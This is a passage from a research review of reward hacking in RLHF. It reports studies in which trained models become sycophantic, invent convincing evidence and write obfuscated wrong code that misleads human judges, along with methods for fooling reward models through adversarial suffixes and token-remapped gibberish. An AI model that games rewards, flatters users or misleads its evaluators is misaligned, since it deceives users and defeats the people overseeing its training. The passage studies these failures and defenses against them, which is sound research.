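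Shapira and colleagues ran experiments that help explain why optimization can push sycophancy in either direction. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. As n increased, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting policy.

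They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts a penalty from every response that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses from the starting policy. If every agreeing response scored exactly 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.5. Applying the penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with this penalty.

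In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models and found that some sycophancy arises after pretraining. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this pattern alone does not show that the reward model caused it.

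### Answers that convince people without being correct

A policy trained on a model of human judgment may learn to mislead both the reward model and people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

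Wen and colleagues trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they used a reward with no input gradient: 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this to imitate people in a pilot study, who had written only a few simple tests per program.

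Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs people accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
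| Wrong outputs people accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so almost none of the rise in approval reflected better answers. Less effort by the judges does not explain the rise, because they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

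The starting model already invented evidence for wrong answers, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

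### Training one model to catch another's exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to catch such exploits during training. They first train a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker gets more reward if its responses also fool the Auditor, and a KL penalty keeps its text plausible. The Hacker is trained with PPO, so it finds its exploits by sampling.

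The Auditor then supervises the training of a new policy, whose reward is r · Aᵞ, where γ sets how much suspicion reduces the score. The formula works as intended only when scores are positive, because shrinking a negative score toward zero raises it. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so whether they are positive depends on how the scores are shifted first.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed.

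| | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Length in a separate experiment (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 |
| PPO with averaged reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

Ordinary PPO roughly doubled both sycophancy and length. The KL penalty reduced them but also removed a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. Slowing the policy down therefore did not target these exploits precisely, and neither did averaging several reward models. The Auditor kept nearly all of the helpfulness and removed most of the added sycophancy. However, Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good responses against measures of true quality, which developers may lack for open-ended tasks.

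Exploits also carried over between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy. A policy may therefore acquire an exploit without being rewarded for sampling it.

### Cases from deployed systems

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The reinforcement learning OpenAI describes matches score-based training.

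The withdrawn GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. Before the release, automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

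This is good evidence that a serious exploit can get through a leading developer's checks, but weaker evidence about the cause. User ratings may well have been the main cause, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no runs that added them one at a time.

The cause is clearer in a later case. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality that had accidentally favored creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions of goblins as any other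 response. Because the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, this concentration is strong evidence that the reward caused the habit.

The habit also spread beyond that setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing the rewarded habit entered the data for later training. Reusing outputs this way can make an exploit persist after the reward that created it is gone. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

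Neither case includes a comparison with training through a reward model's gradient, and public cases are also a biased sample. A developer who saw gibberish during training would stop the run, and the public would probably never hear about it. Known failures in deployed systems read as ordinary text, but because of this bias they are weak evidence of how often training produces gibberish.

### Whether fluent exploits are milder

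A long or flattering answer is arguably a minor problem compared with gibberish. This is often true of length, since a wordy answer may still be correct and just takes longer to read. If sampling turned every potential collapse into excess length, it would help developers considerably.

The reply is much weaker for sycophancy and persuasive errors. Gibberish usually only wastes a training run, while a fluent error can reach users, who may act on it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, even though they could run the code. Developers who check a few outputs by eye can make the same mistake and conclude that the model has improved.

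More human feedback does not necessarily help. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people usually preferred a helpful correction to a polished sycophantic answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Where people share the reward model's error, new comparisons will reinforce it.

Automatic detection is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activations. It had detected faulty code almost perfectly when a model was deliberately trained to produce it, but it did little better than chance on the incorrect programs their own model had learned to write through ordinary PPO.

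## Text experiments that use the reward model's gradient

Policies trained on scores alone learn to write long, flattering and misleading answers, but this does not show whether access to the reward model's gradient would make this behavior worse. A few text experiments use the gradient. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward models with both a gradient-guided search and score-based training.

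Tiwari and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7 billion parameters) flags the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

Simple edits already exposed errors in both. When GPT-4o rephrased solutions, the average score from either 7-billion-parameter model changed by no more than 0.02. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15. Attaching a solution to an unrelated question lowered the scores by only 0.32 and 0.20. (The paper's text describes Skywork as the better of the two at catching unrelated questions, which these averages do not support.)

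### What discreteness costs when the gradient is available

Tiwari and colleagues then took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and searched for a single addition that would raise their average score. For Skywork, they placed the addition after the solution. In one version, the addition was a vector used in place of a token's embedding, and it did not have to match any real token. One such vector substantially raised the smaller Skywork model's average score.

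In the other version, the addition had to consist of real tokens. The search used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, with a growing penalty that pushed each position's mixture toward a single token. Tiwari and colleagues then tested the resulting tokens on eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions that the search had not used. Each pair in the table gives the score on the 2024 solutions, then on the 2025 ones.

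| Tokens added | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 / 0.305 | 0.287 / 0.320 | 0.658 / 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.289 / 0.335 | 0.222 / 0.261 | 0.355 / 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.576 / 0.529 | 0.352 / 0.389 | 0.354 / 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.954 / 0.924 | 0.346 / 0.377 | 0.437 / 0.245 |

For Skywork-1.5B, comparing one vector with one token isolates the effect of discreteness, because the gradient guided both searches and only the permitted inputs differed. A single real token raised the score only from 0.237 to 0.289. This protection disappeared with longer additions, and a 100-token sequence found by the search raised the score to 0.954 and worked almost as well on the new solutions.

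Requiring discrete tokens may reduce the achievable score by less than this comparison suggests, because the relaxed search can miss good tokens. With Skywork-7B, the best single token it found lowered the score from 0.287 to 0.222, although some other token, such as a line break, would probably have left the score about the same. Scoring every token in the vocabulary would identify the best one for a single position. Because the search can miss good tokens, the low scores for Skywork-7B are also weak evidence that larger reward models are safer.

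The sequences that worked on Skywork-1.5B consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Similar sequences also received high rewards. When Tiwari and colleagues perturbed the 100-token sequence, the region of high reward around it was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. Still, a policy would be unlikely to write a hundred such tokens after finishing a solution, and the search did not penalize improbable text. The search tests which inputs the reward model overrates, but not whether training would lead a policy to write them.

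### What sampling found in the same reward models

Tiwari and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using only the reward models' scores. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems, so almost all of the increase in reward was exploitation.

To see how much of the reward gain depended on style, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The rest did not depend on wording, but given the policy's accuracy on the training problems, little of it can have come from correct answers. It probably came from content that the reward model overrates, such as elaborate but faulty derivations.

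The Qwen reward model showed the opposite pattern. Gradient search failed, and the best 100 tokens left the model's score on the 2024 solutions well below its starting value. Yet GRPO reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 steps. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and its accuracy fell to zero.

Sampling succeeded here because it could change more of the response. The gradient search could only insert tokens between the question and a flawed solution. The reward was the lowest score among the solution's steps, so the insertion had to raise the score of the worst step. GRPO could drop the solution, leaving no wrong step to lower the reward. A gradient search over whole responses might have found the same exploit.

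The results for Skywork-1.5B are not directly comparable either. The search achieved a higher reward on the 2025 problems than GRPO did (0.924 against 0.641), but it only had to find one suffix, while GRPO had to teach a policy to write whole solutions. The search also used only 16 solutions and one random seed, and the training runs used a single small policy. The experiments show that these reward models can be exploited with or without the gradient, but not how much the gradient speeds up exploitation.

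### A policy trained through the gradient

In the GRADE experiments (December 2025), Nel trained a language model using the reward model's gradient. The policy, Qwen3-4B, continued film reviews with up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a classifier built on the same network and trained on 5,000 reviews to recognize positive ones. Nel trained the policy for 250 steps with each method, using the same learning rate and KL penalty weight, then tested it on 25,000 new reviews.

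The straight-through version reached a test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. It also moved about 10 to 12 nats from the starting policy, much further than REINFORCE. The gradient therefore made optimization faster per step, but the advantage in computing time was smaller because the straight-through run took about two hours and REINFORCE took about one.

The reward model that Nel optimized also scored the test, so these numbers do not establish that exploitation increased. New prompts can test whether the policy's behavior carries over to other reviews, but not whether the reward model scores those reviews accurately. A learned phrase that the classifier overrates would raise the reward on new prompts too. Without a gold reward from human readers or a second classifier, the rise to 0.763 could reflect better reviews, exploitation or both.

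Nel does not report the untrained policy's score, so it is also unclear how much each method improved on it. REINFORCE barely changed the policy, so its score of 0.617 may be close to the starting score. The straight-through policy earned a higher reward, but Nel's objective also subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence. If the divergence Nel plotted is the one that training penalized, the straight-through policy's 11 nats reduce its total by 1.1 points to about −0.3, compared with roughly 0.6 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE would then have done better on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximize.

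Nel attributes the faster progress to less noisy gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.003 against 0.050 for REINFORCE. The comparison also needs the average size of the gradients, since scaling a gradient down reduces its standard deviation. The ordinary Gumbel-softmax version, which passed blended tokens to the reward model, had a gradient standard deviation of 68 and finished at 0.590, below REINFORCE. Using the reward model's gradient may not make optimization fast if the relaxation makes training unstable.

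The gradient can also guide generation without training. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) describes a method that drafts a response, adjusts its logits to raise the reward, redraws the first token and, if it has changed, regenerates the rest. The method keeps the new token only if the resulting response scores higher, then moves to the next position. Because this check scores real text, it rejects changes that help only a blend of tokens, but it doesn't catch changes that exploit the reward model's errors on real text.

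### Speech tokens judged by other models and by people

Speech research comes closer to the comparison missing from text research. Some text-to-speech systems use a language model to generate discrete speech tokens, which other networks convert into sound. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) trained one such model, CosyVoice 2, with a method they call DiffRO. A reward model predicts the words from the speech tokens, and its gradient passes back to the policy through a Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

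Gao, Du and Zhang had separate speech recognizers transcribe the finished audio. The error rate fell from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. Training through the gradient on discrete tokens can therefore bring real improvement, at least in how clearly the system pronounces words. They do not report results for increasing amounts of optimization, so it is unclear where the improvement would peak.

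In another of their experiments, the proxy score changed much more than the quality of the actual output. They rewarded the policy for producing poor speech, rated 2 on a five-point scale. The reward model's average rating of the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate model's rating of the audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. Gao, Du and Zhang explain that the networks producing the sound had learned from clean audio and removed the noise. When they converted the audio back into tokens, the reward model rated those tokens 3.47. Most of the gap therefore came from the conversion to sound rather than from disagreement between the two rating models.

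DiffRO later became part of the post-training for a larger system, *CosyVoice 3* (2025). Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *RRPO* that DiffRO can also teach exploits. When they used it to make speech more emotional, the policy added mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the speech from 1 to 5. The average rating for emotional expression rose from 3.52 with supervised fine-tuning to 3.65 with DiffRO, but naturalness fell from 3.72 to 3.61. The 95% confidence intervals for naturalness overlap, so the ratings are only weak evidence that quality fell.

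Wang, Gao and colleagues say the gradient amplified the reward model's flaws, but they did not train a policy on the same reward model's scores alone for comparison. Instead, they kept the gradient and fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 labeled clips, using techniques that made it less sensitive to small changes. Ratings then rose to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. The extra labels may account for some of the improvement, but the result shows that developers can reduce exploitation without withholding the gradient.

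Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for speech in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, though without matching KL divergence. They trained CosyVoice 2 separately with DiffRO and GRPO, using the same KL penalty weight and rewarding recognizable words in both cases, and measured word errors and how closely the voice matched the intended speaker.

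| | Word errors, Chinese | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Word errors, English | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.28% | 77.64 | 6.07% | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 77.00 | 5.69% | 70.01 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 77.26 | 5.97% | 70.26 |

DiffRO removed more errors than GRPO but reduced speaker similarity more, which neither method rewarded. For each percentage point of error removed, DiffRO lost 0.74 points of similarity in Chinese and GRPO lost 0.67. In English, DiffRO lost 2.2 points and GRPO lost 6.1. Similarity is only an indirect sign of exploitation, and GRPO's English improvement was so small that its English ratio is unreliable. Still, these figures are not evidence that DiffRO does more damage for the same improvement.

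GRPO's results deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 training steps, while DiffRO's stayed stable. The argument for sampling predicts the opposite, but exploitation may not have caused GRPO's decline. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), which trains a speech model from scores alone, distinguishes reward hacking from policy collapse, in which the optimized score also falls. Gao, Li and colleagues do not say which happened to GRPO.

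### DNA and protein sequences

Biological sequences also consist of discrete tokens, and researchers have trained generators of them with and without the reward model's gradient. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model that starts from a fully masked DNA sequence and fills in its 200 letters over many steps. Their method, DRAKES, uses Gumbel-softmax to pass the reward's gradient back through those steps. The reward model predicted how strongly a sequence would activate genes in a liver cell line.

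Wang, Uehara and colleagues evaluated the sequences with a second activity model, trained on a different part of the same dataset. They also used an independent classifier, trained on another kind of measurement, to predict whether the DNA would be accessible in those cells, as active sequences should be. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) later compared DRAKES with two methods that use only scores, DDPO and its own method, VIDD. The last two rows of the table come from that comparison.

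| | Predicted activity | Judged accessible | Correlation with natural DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DDPO (scores only) | 7.38 | 8.6% | 0.40 |
| VIDD (scores only) | 8.28 | 82.0% | 0.16 |

Removing the penalty from DRAKES raised predicted activity but lowered the share of sequences judged accessible, which is overoptimization. This overoptimization did not show up in the second activity model's predictions. Wang, Uehara and colleagues explain that the two parts of the dataset contained many similar sequences, so the second model was not independent enough to serve as a gold reward.

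DDPO did far worse on the independent measure even though it had no access to the gradient. This does not show that sampling causes more exploitation, because DDPO also raised predicted activity more, and *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* did not match the methods by KL divergence. Its DRAKES figures are for the version without a penalty. However, VIDD, which also used only scores, raised predicted activity the most and still kept 82% of its sequences accessible. The two score-based methods therefore differed from each other far more than VIDD differed from unpenalized DRAKES.

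Using the gradient did not necessarily save time either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2025) trained a DNA model using reward scores rather than the reward model's gradient. It reached a higher reward than DRAKES and generated sequences that were more probable under the original model. Training took 97 minutes and 10.6 GB of memory, compared with 268 minutes and 66.4 GB for DRAKES, because it did not send a gradient back through every generation step. They did not report an independent measure of activity, so their result concerns speed and not exploitation.

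In an experiment on proteins, overoptimization through the reward model's gradient canceled the benefit of training. Wang, Uehara and colleagues rewarded predicted stability and used a separate network to check whether each protein would fold into the intended shape. Without a KL penalty, all the sequences had positive predicted stability, but only 34.1% also passed the folding check, about the same share as passed both tests before training. With the penalty, 78.6% passed both.

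### The experiment still missing

None of these studies trains a text policy both with and without the reward model's gradient, then uses a gold reward to compare the results at matched KL divergence. Such an experiment would start every run from the same policy and use one reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary. One set of runs would use the score-function gradient and the other the straight-through gradient. Both would generate discrete text, so the reward model would score the same kind of input and only the training signal would differ.

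The runs would have to continue until the gold reward had peaked under both methods. GRADE's 250 steps were too few, since REINFORCE had hardly moved. Nel's runs took one to two hours on a single GPU, so longer runs with several random seeds would be feasible at that scale. Each method would also need its own learning rate, because a rate that suits one may hardly move the other.

The gold reward would need to come from people, correct answers, or a model trained on different data. The DNA results show why a second reward model trained on similar data is not enough. Researchers could then compare gold rewards at the same KL divergence and at the same proxy reward. The second comparison matters because, at equal KL divergence, a score-function run might look less exploitative only because it had optimized the reward less.

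Two further sets of runs would help explain any difference. The first would use an estimator like REBAR, which uses the reward's gradient to reduce noise but has the same average update as REINFORCE. If the straight-through policy exploited the reward model more at equal proxy reward and the REBAR policy did not, the likely cause would be the straight-through estimator's bias rather than lower noise. The second set would pass blended tokens to the reward model. Comparing these runs with the straight-through runs would test the effect of discreteness, since both use the reward model's gradient.

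A smaller experiment could fix the mismatch in *Reward Under Attack* by giving a gradient-guided search and a score-only search the same flawed solutions and the same 100 positions to fill, then counting how many times each runs the reward model to reach a given score. Comparing the counts would show how much withholding the gradient slows the discovery of an exploit. It would not show whether a policy would learn to write the exploit, because neither search has to produce text that is probable under the policy.

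## Whether sampling, pretraining or the KL penalty keeps outputs close to ordinary text

Language models trained on a reward model's scores, without its gradient, often keep writing readable text for hundreds of updates. Under the manifold premise, sampling explains this, but ordinary RLHF also starts from a pretrained model and often penalizes KL divergence from it. Either could keep the text readable, and both could also be used when training a policy through the reward model's gradient.

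### How sampling keeps a policy near its start

Sampling has some effect by itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer chemistry questions, with no KL penalty. Two methods, GRPO and a simpler one that ignored wrong answers, reinforced correct answers sampled from the policy. Two others learned from a fixed set of answers from another source. At the same accuracy, the models trained on their own samples had a significantly smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

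A model that answers a question correctly 25% of the time can reach perfect accuracy by dropping its wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the original model is then log 4, or 1.4 nats. It would be just as accurate if it always gave one correct answer that it originally wrote once in a million attempts, but the divergence would be 13.8 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when every response is either right or wrong, policy gradients converge, under certain conditions, to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest divergence.

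This does little to stop exploitation. If the checker also accepts an exploit that makes up one in a million of the starting model's responses, the nearest policy that always passes the checker writes it four times in a million. The exploit stays rare only because the starting model rarely wrote it. The proof also doesn't cover reward models, which give nearly every response a different score.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy Llama and Qwen models lost on other tasks while learning a new one. Models trained with GRPO lost about as much with a KL penalty as without one, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore credit training on the policy's own samples with limiting this loss. But in their simulations, the benefit depended on the starting policy. When that policy had a single peak, training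 on its own samples caused a greater loss of old knowledge than supervised training did (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1). When it had separate peaks for old and new knowledge, training on its own samples left the old peak largely intact, while supervised training caused a loss of 0.12.

Both studies rewarded correct answers and measured forgetting, not exploitation. They also compared sampling from the current policy with supervised training. Straight-through training samples from the current policy too, so these results do not predict how it would differ from PPO.

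### A search that starts from gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed both the readable starting point and the KL penalty. Their method, TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), takes a response written by an ordinary language model and replaces its tokens with others using a fixed substitution. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores. As in ordinary RLHF, the policy samples discrete tokens and gets no gradient from the reward model.

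One version of the substitution shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other pairs a policy and a reward model that number their tokens differently, and looks up the policy's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary. The targets were two Skywork reward models, one ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues tested each trained policy on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

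| Text scored | Llama-based reward model: mean reward | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based reward model: mean reward | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, tokens renumbered | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, vocabulary shuffled | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

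With the Llama-based reward model, the policy with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 before training, well below the scores for random tokens. Only 9 of its 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's. By the end of training all 800 did, although none formed a coherent answer. The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model does not overrate gibberish in general, so training had to find particular kinds of gibberish that the model overrates, using only its scores.

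A policy that learns only from sampled text and its scores can therefore find off-manifold exploits. Shuffling the vocabulary is reversible, so the policy could in principle have learned the new token mapping and written ordinary English. The texts it could produce and the rewards they earned were essentially the same as in normal training without a penalty. The shuffle changed which texts were probable at the start and how well the network's knowledge of language matched the text the reward model read. Much of the protection in ordinary RLHF must therefore come from the policy's starting point.

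The experiment did not remove pretraining entirely, because the policy was still a pretrained model and its text kept regularities such as repetition after the substitution. A search that began with uniformly random tokens might have found nothing. The baselines also did not include the same policy trained without the substitution, or one trained through the reward model's gradient. The results therefore do not show how much starting from readable text delays such exploits, or how much sooner a gradient would find them.

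The exploit could also depend on the whole response. When Zhang and colleagues cut the renumbered responses short, the average reward stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. The average then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. Testing a reward model on short pieces of gibberish could miss an error like this.

### Overrated responses from an ordinary starting model

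A policy that initially writes readable text can also find strange exploits if the reward favors them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses only scores, but the second reward model's scores steer the search toward the first one's mistakes.

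An attack counted as successful if the target reward model preferred the policy's response to an ordinary one and a better judge disagreed. With a larger reward model as the judge, Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of training prompts, compared with 8% for a policy trained in the usual way for three times the optimal number of steps. When humans judged examples of attacks on three leading reward models, Adv-RM succeeded on 100%, 83% and 79% of them, compared with 18–24% for ordinary overoptimization.

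Some of the overrated responses repeated the prompt, some lacked punctuation, and some had nonsense in the middle of a long text. The ordinary overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Both policies started from the same pretrained model and learned by sampling, so the difference came from the reward. Starting from a pretrained model makes strange exploits less likely to appear in ordinary training, but a policy can still learn them.

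Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, each ranking an ordinary response above one that Adv-RM had found. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In experiments with a gold reward model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay hacking. The procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

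This delay came entirely from correcting the reward model's errors. Hacking could also start late in another experiment because the reward model is more accurate, even if sampling contributed nothing.

### What the KL penalty adds

A KL penalty can also help preserve fluency, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes. Splitting the penalty in two shows why:

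−β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = β log π₀(y) − β log π(y)

The first term rewards text to which the starting model π₀ assigns high probability, and the second rewards variety. *RIFF* (2024), which trains a model to paraphrase text, calls the first term a grammar reward because it discourages the ungrammatical paraphrases that training with sampling can produce.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it favors grammatical text only if that model writes grammatically. In TOMPA, the starting model π₀ assigns high probability to token sequences that turn into gibberish after the substitution, so a penalty would have slowed the policy's movement away from π₀ without making the scored text readable.

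How well the KL penalty keeps out gibberish in ordinary training depends on its coefficient, β. TOMPA's best gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy, a 26-point advantage at β = 0.1 can offset a starting probability as low as e⁻²⁶⁰. For a 2,048-token response, the starting model must therefore give each token a probability of about 88% on average, which little gibberish would achieve. At β = 0.01, the required average falls to about 28%. Repetitive gibberish might reach that, because language models predict repetition well.

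Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve quality, as distinct from readability, in their experiments. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

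"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the model's movement away from its starting point. In the paper's experiments, this limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though the researchers could not explain why. A PPO run with no KL penalty may therefore still be somewhat restrained by the update limit, which has nothing to do with discrete outputs.

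### Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate

Two 2026 methods try to steer training toward responses that the reward model scores accurately. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness. Their objective is

J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. To estimate how the penalty changes, the software takes a small trial step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This needs only scores, not the reward model's input gradient.

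Ackermann and colleagues assume that similar responses have similar true quality, so if the proxy reward differs sharply between two similar responses, at least one score must be wrong. They prove that avoiding steep regions makes such pairs less likely, but only for policies with continuous, normally distributed outputs. They acknowledge that distance between responses is hard to define for text.

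The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied preferences for training a reward model and later judged the policy's responses against reference answers. In others, the policies solved school mathematics problems, and either a program or a small language model that had seen the correct answer graded their solutions.

| | Win rate against reference answers (3B model) | Math accuracy, language-model judge (1.5B model) | Math accuracy, program check (1.5B model) |
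|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped greatly with the judge, which a policy could fool, and made almost no difference with the program. It also raised the win rate even though every run in the first column stopped early, at its best point, so in this setting the penalty did more than early stopping could. Gao and colleagues' result may not hold for other models and settings.

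A related experiment casts doubt on whether staying close to the starting model is the main source of protection. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarization policies with a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy. The resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and helped in three of the four models tested. Each period multiplies the ideal policy's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i periods the ideal policy is proportional to π₀ exp(ir/β), the same as with a fixed penalty of β/i. Yet no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets, so the path of training must have made the difference. During each period, the steepness and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs rose and then fell together.

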